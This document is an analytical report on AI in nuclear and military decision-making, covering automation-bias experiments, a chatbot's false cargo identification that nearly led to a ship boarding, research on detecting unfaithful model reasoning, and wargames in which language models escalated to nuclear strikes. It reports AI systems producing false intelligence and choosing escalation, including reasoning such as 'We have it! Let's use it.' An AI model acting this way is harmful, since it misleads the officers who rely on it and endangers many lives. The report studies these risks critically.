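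Engineers can also limit what a narrow model can do. They could let it flag a doubtful missile track but never delete one, so a wrong flag might mislead an officer but could not hide the track. For small networks, they can sometimes prove that the output stays within set limits for a defined range of inputs. These methods suit software that detects faulty sensors, predicts breakdowns or sorts the data from one sensor. They are much harder to apply to a model that merges many feeds, and nobody could test every input that a general language model accepts. Hays describes Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency to certify how AI systems behave in new or hostile settings. He calls such certification a prerequisite for trusting AI in systems with existential stakes.

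Opacity matters less where people can check the finished product. The language-model assistants that suggest changes to interceptor software are opaque, but people can inspect the code they suggest. The Department of the Air Force manual already applies its rules to automatically generated source code. A developer could therefore use an opaque model to help write software for a nuclear weapon, provided that the weapon ran only code that independent reviewers had read.

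Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may eventually make more uses acceptable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Using the signal to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate the activity in a model's successive layers into words as the model writes each part of its reasoning. They then use this record to detect where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

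Both methods could help most with planning and intelligence assistants, where staff may have hours to study an answer. They require access to the model's internal activity, which companies often withhold from customers, so a government would need a model with public weights or a contract granting access. The methods can also make mistakes, so users would have to test them before relying on them. In early warning, engineers could use them to look for faults before a model entered service. During an alarm, an officer would have only a few minutes to read the analysis and decide whether to believe it.

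## When people trust the machine too much

An officer with only minutes to judge a warning may accept the software's output without question. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. People make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, for example by treating a false missile track as real. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as an officer might if a filter had discarded the signal of a real launch.

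The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice from a machine. A frightened officer might not believe a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Petrov was right to reject his computer's report in 1983, but a habit of distrusting computers would also lead officers to ignore good software.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits Podvig's view that Soviet operators were safer because they expected their equipment to malfunction.

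### Air defence in 2003 and 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects automatically and tries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems. The established practice was to default to the automated settings, which made it easier for these failures to lead to accidents and meant that crews who trusted the machine were doing what their organisation normally expected.

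The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

People took part in the decision to fire in all these cases. The Patriot crews relied on a machine that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake of overruling correct information from theirs. Requiring human approval for an attack would not have prevented either mistake, because it does not help the person judge whether the machine is right.

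### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a more recent case, involving a chatbot. The American military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

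The report circulated across the military, which made plans to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the interception.

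The account is based on four unnamed sources. CNN asked the Pentagon and the analyst's command in Hawaii for comment, but neither replied. Lillis and Cohen could not learn what the ship was really carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The incident's only connection to nuclear weapons was the supposed purpose of the cargo, and it did not involve nuclear command.

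One source said the report "almost started a war". Whether it did depends on how China would have responded to a boarding, which nobody can know. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons on a huge scale. Biddle's stronger point is that the mistake happened under direct human supervision, since a person asked the question, received the answer and sent the report.

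The table shows how the error passed from the chatbot to the boarding party. The possible checks are inferred from the published account, which does not specify the checks the military's own rules required.

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks a chatbot about the manifest | Allow only tools tested for this kind of question | Different units used different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output |
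| The chatbot combines two kinds of intelligence | Require it to cite the passage that describes the cargo | It gave a false identification |
| The analyst receives the answer | Compare it with the original reports | The error survived |
| AI writes the intelligence report | Mark which findings came from a chatbot | The report looked like any other |
| The report goes out | Have a second analyst work from the original evidence | It circulated across the military |
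| Commanders plan the interception | Ask for separate confirmation of the cargo | Aircraft took off and a boarding team got ready |
| The operation is about to begin | Examine the underlying intelligence | Officials found the error |

Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, though the account does not say how carefully the analyst checked it. The officers who planned the boarding apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so automation bias does not explain their behaviour. They trusted a kind of document that normally contains an analyst's own judgement, and even an officer who distrusted chatbots had no reason to apply that distrust here. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence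 product.

The mix of sources may also have made the claim look better supported than it was. A reader who sees that a finding draws on both public information and intercepted signals may assume that each supports it, but here the chatbot that combined them produced the false identification. A model that merges satellite and radar data could mislead a warning officer in the same way.

Officials could correct the mistake because the original intelligence still existed and the operation had not begun. Military planners can delay a boarding or recall an aircraft. The teams that assess a missile warning have three minutes in Blair's timetable, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

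Pressure to work quickly may also have contributed. Some older intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically. One said chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the article gives no number.

### The school in Minab

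The evidence about AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is weaker. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission later said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The American military opened an investigation in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings.

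American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the opening bombardment with the aid of the Maven Smart System, AI software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. The claim that AI contributed to the strike on the school comes from media reports citing American officials, who blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. No published finding establishes whether the software proposed the school as a target, or whether staff working without it would have noticed that the intelligence was outdated.

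Outdated intelligence can cause such a strike without AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compared targets with recent satellite images might detect that a building had become a school, but one that relied on the same old records as the targeting staff would probably repeat their mistake.

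### Experiments on human reliance

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly because researchers know when the advice is wrong. The largest experiment on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, with 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After giving an answer, they usually received advice and could change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They varied at random whether the advice was right.

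Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, their likelihood of changing depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the statistical model, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

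The differences are modest, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice may have been right. Another result is a better measure of how well people chose when to follow that advice. Among participants who had done badly in practice, changes made on the AI's advice improved the answer about half the time for those with the least background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most.

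Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The first two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the visible parts of the aircraft.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
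|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

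The figures in the first row understate the danger of bad advice because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, they estimated from their model that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following its advice (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance (15.0 to 21.3 per cent). The cadets did much better, but they still followed wrong advice in about one in 12 such rounds.

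The 44.4 per cent in the second row is poor evidence of how often people reject sound advice, because it seems to include many cadets who had already given the right answer, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The paper concludes from this row that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 rounds, which is nearly every round with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524. Only about half of those should have been contradictions, because the advice was right or wrong at random.

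It is also unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the civilians. The cadets were volunteers from a group of 529 and received a little course credit. They took the survey about three years after the civilians and correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Background in AI made no significant difference in that analysis, which weakens the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about the technology. Military training might explain the result, but so might motivation or the way West Point selects its students.

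Both experiments tested only errors of commission, so they cannot show how often an officer would miss an attack because a program had raised no alarm. That is the main danger of software that removes doubtful missile tracks. Cadets answering a 12-minute survey also had no commander waiting for a report and no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend similar tests with more experienced officers and with non-commissioned officers.

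### How well the remedies work

The evidence for training is the most encouraging, though no experiment here randomly assigned people to training. The cadets were about ten percentage points less likely than the civilians to follow wrong advice, and their education may explain some of the difference. But the nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire, since people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none.

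Familiarity with AI does not seem to determine by itself whether people trust it too much. CNN's sources blamed young analysts who had grown up with chatbots, yet the cadets were about 22 years old on average and more cautious than civilians of their age. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. Practice at finding plausible mistakes may therefore be more useful than general lessons about AI. The US Army already has a widely adopted data literacy course, which Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel and former special operations intelligence officer, created in 2021. Months before the incident with the Chinese ship, Clark warned in *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025) about depending too much on AI. A convincing test of such training would randomly assign analysts to different courses and later slip false answers into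 their ordinary work.

Another remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Neither experiment measured its effect, because every participant had to answer before receiving advice. The error rates of 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets were therefore recorded with this safeguard in place. They could be higher when people see the machine's answer first, as the analyst who asked about the ship's cargo apparently did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage users to question a program's output and check it independently, but they don't say how much these designs help.

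A second person could reduce the risk further if both people work from the original evidence. If each had the cadets' 8.3 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it less than 1 per cent of the time. That independence is hard to achieve. A second analyst who reads only the first one's report adds little protection, and a plausible enough falsehood may fool both.

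Labels that identify AI as the source had almost no measured effect. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one, and neither this difference nor the civilians' was statistically significant. A note saying "produced with AI" may therefore do little to make readers more sceptical. In the case of the Chinese ship, such a note could still have prompted officers to ask whether anyone had checked the chatbot's claim against the manifest. A link to the relevant passage in the original intelligence would have let them check the claim themselves. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require traceable systems, as Schuler notes, but they did not stop this report from circulating.

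The experiments did not test a displayed probability, such as "70 per cent likely to be hostile", so the nearest evidence comes from telling participants how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. In the nine-country survey, describing an AI as extensively tested raised the chance that people changed their answer by about 1.7 percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

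Paying attention to how reliable a system is said to be makes sense if the description is true. In these experiments the description was uninformative, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either one. The cadets' greater sensitivity to the description would therefore have made them easier to mislead with a false assurance. Displayed probabilities carry the same risk when a model is badly calibrated. Adding an explanation may not solve the problem, because Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

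All these remedies can fail if an organisation rewards speed or makes accepting the machine's output the default. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with senior commanders, not the operator. The Patriot units' reliance on automated settings was a fault of this kind.

American military leaders disagree about how to use the time AI saves. In Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), a Pentagon official describes tools that help troops identify targets and strike them faster, while officials at Special Operations Command talk about giving troops more time to focus. An analyst can use the saved time to read the original evidence only if commanders don't demand the next report sooner.

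Nuclear planners could require any important claim from a model to come with the original evidence and a judgement from someone who has not seen the model's answer. That would be practical for an intelligence assessment prepared over several days. In missile warning, there would be no time to start a new review after the alarm, so the second judgement would have to come from officers already watching separate satellite and radar feeds.

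## Fear and stress in a nuclear crisis

The cadets and civilians who judged pictures of aircraft were in no danger. A president told of incoming missiles would have to decide whether to kill millions of people, perhaps with only minutes left to live. Fear could distort that decision even without AI. AI might add to the strain by sending more information faster, or ease it by giving calm advice.

### What acute stress does to judgement

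Acute stress is the body's short-term response to a threat. Adrenaline rises within seconds. Cortisol, a slower stress hormone, usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the threat begins.

Stress can make people settle on an answer too early. Giora Keinan, in *Decision Making under Stress* (1987), gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and told some of them to expect electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and went through them in a less orderly way. This happened whether or not they could avoid the shocks. A president under similar stress might choose to strike before considering whether to wait.

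Stress also impairs memory. Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied more than 500 American military personnel in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Each went through one physically rough interrogation and one milder one. Those later shown a live line-up correctly identified the rough interrogator 30 per cent of the time and the milder one 62 per cent of the time. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled dozens of laboratory experiments and found that stress on average impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and the ability to switch between ways of seeing a problem. Its effects on self-control were mixed.

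Laboratory experiments on stress do not measure how a head of government would behave in a nuclear crisis. Most volunteers are students, and the stress is mild because ethics committees do not allow researchers to terrify people. Many experiments also test people 20 minutes or more after the stress begins, when cortisol is high, but a president would have to decide sooner. Stress tends to impair practised routines less than unfamiliar judgements, which probably helps missile crews more than the president.

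### A Soviet submarine in 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine's crew had apparently never received it. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow. It was very hot inside, and carbon dioxide was building up.

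Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky calmed down after talking to two other officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade. In Arkhipov's account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired past it and the captain ordered an urgent dive and prepared to use the torpedo. Arkhipov recognised that the Americans were only signalling. The National Security Archive has published both accounts, and historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

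Stress was only one of several causes, because heat, bad air and exhaustion can also impair judgement. Savitsky also didn't know about the signalling procedure, and even a calm adviser who had never heard of it would have had to guess what the explosions meant. Arkhipov breathed the same air as his captain but judged the situation better, so stress did not affect everyone equally.

### Slovic and Lin's argument

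Slovic and Lin argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war even if it never recommends a strike, because it shapes the information that reaches leaders whose judgement already has predictable weaknesses. One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing. People judge risks partly by how they feel, but their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. They can understand two million deaths as a number but feel little more than they would about 100,000.

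The other weakness is that people can attend to only a few things at once. A single goal, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, may then outweigh everything else. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. The benefits of reaching the goal are immediate and easy to picture. Ruined harvests, mass displacement and the collapse of health care around the world are harder to imagine, so they may get less weight than they deserve.

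Their main evidence comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic and four other researchers. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner, with no more American deaths. Each participant first saw one version of the strike, which killed either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, and later saw both versions side by side.

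| Civilians killed | Support when shown alone | Support when shown beside the other strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31.6% | About 35% |
| 2 million | 27.6% | 5.1% |

Among participants who saw only one strike, support was four percentage points lower when the strike caused 20 times as many deaths. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had found a similarly small gap in 2017, when approval was about 56 per cent for the smaller strike and 48 per cent for the larger. Numbing may not explain all of this insensitivity, because people who reject any nuclear attack on principle will reject both versions regardless of the death toll.

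When participants saw the two strikes together, the difference in deaths was obvious, and support for the larger one fell sharply. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. Shops use this decoy effect when they put a poor offer next to the one they want to sell. Participants had already answered once, which may have influenced their second answer.

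*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also reports evidence for the prominence effect. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American troop deaths rose. The desire to punish can also increase support for a strike. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), support was higher among people who favoured punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty. Slovic and Lin add that a strike can seem virtuous when people see it as protecting troops or punishing an aggressor.

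With AI, warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. As Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* summarises, Slovic and Lin had earlier argued that short, emotional, visual messages on social media encourage fast intuition over careful thought. A stream of AI alerts about a rival's missiles could have the same effect, keeping a leader focused on the immediate threat rather than the long-term consequences of a nuclear war.

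More accurate software would not necessarily help. The survey participants had exact casualty figures and still gave them little weight. Slovic and Lin also describe an imaginary exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of preparation. Launchers also move to avoid being destroyed, but a frightened official may not think of that.

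The experiment cannot establish the argument's claims that fear and faster information make numbing worse, because the survey participants were not under stress and no AI advised them. Stress research makes the claim about fear plausible, since a person who examines fewer options under stress will probably also examine fewer consequences. To test the claim about AI, researchers would have to run the same simulated crisis with and without a stream of machine-written alerts.

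*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* extends the concern to authoritarian leaders, whom fewer institutions can restrain. It lists the prominence effect, overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting one's plans to go more smoothly than they will) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together). AI could strengthen this last illusion by merging scattered reports into one tidy account.

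### A president in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Hamburg peace institute IFSH, have come closer to the conditions of a real warning. In their simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, a participant wears a virtual reality headset and plays the president. It opens with an alarm and a voice telling the president to follow a military officer, according to *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D’Agostino, 2022). IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes wailing sirens and advisers talking urgently. The president has about 15 minutes to respond to a report of incoming nuclear missiles.

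The advisers offer three written options. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, writes that the most moderate would kill at least five million people and the most extensive up to 45 million. He had trouble concentrating on the details because people were shouting at him through his earpiece and from the screens.

Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to the Program on Science and Global Security at Princeton University, which helped design the project. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, and ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Kütt told Borger that very few people had chosen not to respond. This was a remark to a reporter during the research, so it is only a rough guide to the results.

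According to their Program on Science and Global Security seminar summary, the researchers concluded that a president facing an incoming strike may not make the rational decision that American policy assumes. The choice to retaliate does not establish this by itself, because a president could decide to retaliate against a real attack after careful thought. The transcripts of the simulated crises and follow-up interviews, which Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited in *Nuclear Biscuit*, are a better guide to whether participants weighed the evidence and the alternatives.

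The list of options may explain part of the result. In a separate survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch when the list included an instruction not to launch than when it offered only strikes with different death tolls. Those who switched would otherwise have chosen the fewest casualties. Weiner told Scientific American that these people had wanted a fourth choice but lacked the "presence of mind" to ask for it. Because this happened in a survey, without sirens or shouting, it would be wrong to attribute the choices in virtual reality to stress alone.

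The simulation is also limited because participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made them less careful or less afraid. Students and policy staff also lack a president's experience and responsibility. Former officials still found it convincing. Richard Burt, who negotiated nuclear arms reductions with the Soviet Union, said that you leave it "a changed person". His reaction suggests that the simulation conveys the pressure, but cannot show how he or anyone else would decide in a real attack.

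### Would a machine without fear steady its users?

Because a computer does not panic, it could keep every option on the screen, remind the president of facts that a frightened person might forget, and repeat that the radars had not yet confirmed the attack. Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning information is verified and presented. If stress makes people overlook alternatives, a program that reliably displays them should help.

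Calm advice from a machine is useful only if frightened people can understand it correctly and tell when to follow it. In 1988, a US Navy ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after crew members under stress misread or misreported the airliner as a descending F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation that year found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, is another danger, and *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) associates it with decision-makers under stress.

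A calm program can also give harmful advice. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push its users towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) contends that a machine weighs risk differently from humans because it is not fighting to survive. This difference matters most if leaders defer to the machine, since a president who decides independently still has reason to fear the consequences.

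The way software presents options could matter more than its lack of emotion. Kimball fears that an algorithm could draw up the president's menu of strikes. If it offered six where a human staff would have offered three, the largest might make the others look restrained, as the two-million-death strike did in the survey. This could happen even if the program made no errors and recommended nothing.

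The same evidence suggests a cheap improvement. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. They also recommend checklists and independent challenges to slow the decision. A printed card could do most of this, so designers who want software to steady a president would have to show that the software works better than a card.

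### Whether fear protects

Deterrence works only if leaders fear retaliation. Some experimental evidence suggests that fear also restrains people more generally. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, republished by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, describes two survey experiments in which vivid information about the effects of an attack on a city made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, as did mentioning the risk of retaliation. Participants were more willing to support an attack if the president had decided on it, so people may be less cautious when someone else is responsible.

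These results are a reason not to present nuclear war to leaders only as tables and probabilities. A planning program that gives a casualty estimate instead of describing burned cities may remove something that makes people hesitate. But the participants were considering whether to start a nuclear war, with time to read and no missiles approaching. Dread under those conditions differs from panic during an alarm, and the experiments on stress and memory concern something much closer to panic.

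Fear of retaliation may also stop restraining a president who believes that the enemy has already launched. The president would then have a reason to fire at once, for fear of losing the missiles in their silos, and a reason to wait, for fear of starting a war over a false alarm. Warning software could influence which fear is stronger. A screen that showed only the incoming tracks and the minutes left would encourage the president to fire. Adding how many previous warnings had been false, and which sensors had yet to report, would make the president more likely to wait.

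## AI in nuclear planning and the evidence from simulated crises

A president usually chooses from a list of options that other people have drawn up, so those people influence the decision. General Cotton wanted software that would help his staff produce options within minutes.

### How a planning tool ranks options

No public document explains how Strategic Command's planning software works, but any tool of this kind needs the same basic inputs:

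- Forces: which weapons are ready, where they are and how soon they could strike.
- Targets: what the enemy has, where it is and how well protected it is.
- Objectives: what the strike should achieve, such as destroying missile launchers.
- Constraints: what planners rule out, such as flying over a neutral country.

The software matches weapons to targets in many combinations and discards those that break a constraint. It then predicts the results of the rest and sorts them by score. The simplest score is a weighted sum:

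score = (w₁ × damage) + (w₂ × safety) + (w₃ × restraint)

Here damage means harm to the enemy's launchers, safety means protection of one's own forces, and restraint means a low risk of widening the war. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts.

Suppose an enemy has sunk a warship and started moving its missile launchers. Planners score each of three options out of ten on each measure. The figures are invented, and the first two weights stay at 1.

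| Option | Damage | Safety | Restraint | Score if w₃ = 1 | Score if w₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear strike | 9 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Conventional strike | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Hold fire and negotiate | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Doubling the weight on restraint reverses the list. The original order holds until the weight reaches 1.2, and above about 1.33 it is fully reversed. Nobody can measure the correct weight, because it expresses how much extra risk of a wider war a government will accept to destroy more launchers. If a contractor set the weight years earlier, a president who sees only the ranking adopts the contractor's judgement without knowing it.

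A badly stated objective can do the same damage. If destroying launchers were the only goal planners gave the tool, the scores would be 9, 6 and 1, and the nuclear strike would appear to be clearly the best option.

A missing option is harder to notice. If planners had asked only for strikes, the conventional strike would have ranked first at the higher weight, with 20 points, and nobody would have seen that negotiating would have scored 24. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, lists four broad choices in a war with a nuclear-armed adversary: escalate, reduce the intensity without giving up one's aims, concede the disputed issue, or carry on as before. Software that matches weapons to targets covers escalation well but the other three choices poorly.

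A ranking can also hide uncertainty. Suppose planners know only that the damage from the nuclear strike will be between 6 and 10. With all the weights at 1, the strike's score could be anything from 14 to 18, which might put it first or last, even if the list shows it only in first place.

Designers could show a range for each score and repeat the ranking with different weights. This is harder with language models, which can propose a diplomatic offer as easily as a strike but have no list of scoring weights that staff can read or change. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's priorities from its choices. They have done this mainly through wargames, in which players act for governments in an imagined crisis.

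### The first experiments with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now outdated, in scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyber attack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear action.

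Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Sudden jumps in escalation were common and hard to predict. Nuclear actions were much rarer. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none, while for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat they made up 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of all actions. GPT-3.5 took so many actions that it still averaged 1.2 nuclear ones per simulation in the calm scenario.

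The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, which had not had the further training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Its stated reasons for one attack included "We have it! Let's use it." Governments are unlikely to deploy such a model, but the result suggests that restraint depends heavily on the later training, which users can sometimes undo.

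*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, were asked to advise the American president. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams in the same game, which was run 80 times for each set-up. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

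GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the experts did for 16 of the 21 actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were dangerous. The president's instructions listed avoiding escalation as a priority, but GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with those instructions than without them. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results, so the models could not show how a change of leader might affect a government's choices.

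### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most widely discussed experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games covered seven scenarios and lasted 329 turns in total.

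On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not the numbers used to rank them. When a side chose an action on the nuclear rungs, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would move that action one to three rungs higher.

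The table gives results for each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure includes every action ranked at or above limited nuclear use, two of which are only threats to destroy cities. The overcount is probably small, because Payne mentions only three occasions when a side made such a threat without earlier nuclear use. Accidents may also account for some of the cases.

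All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. It did so by the fourth turn of a game played under a prompt in which failure to act first meant "certain destruction". GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had picked a lower rung and the accident rule escalated its choice.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model may look restrained in one setting and become dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different and often graver threats.

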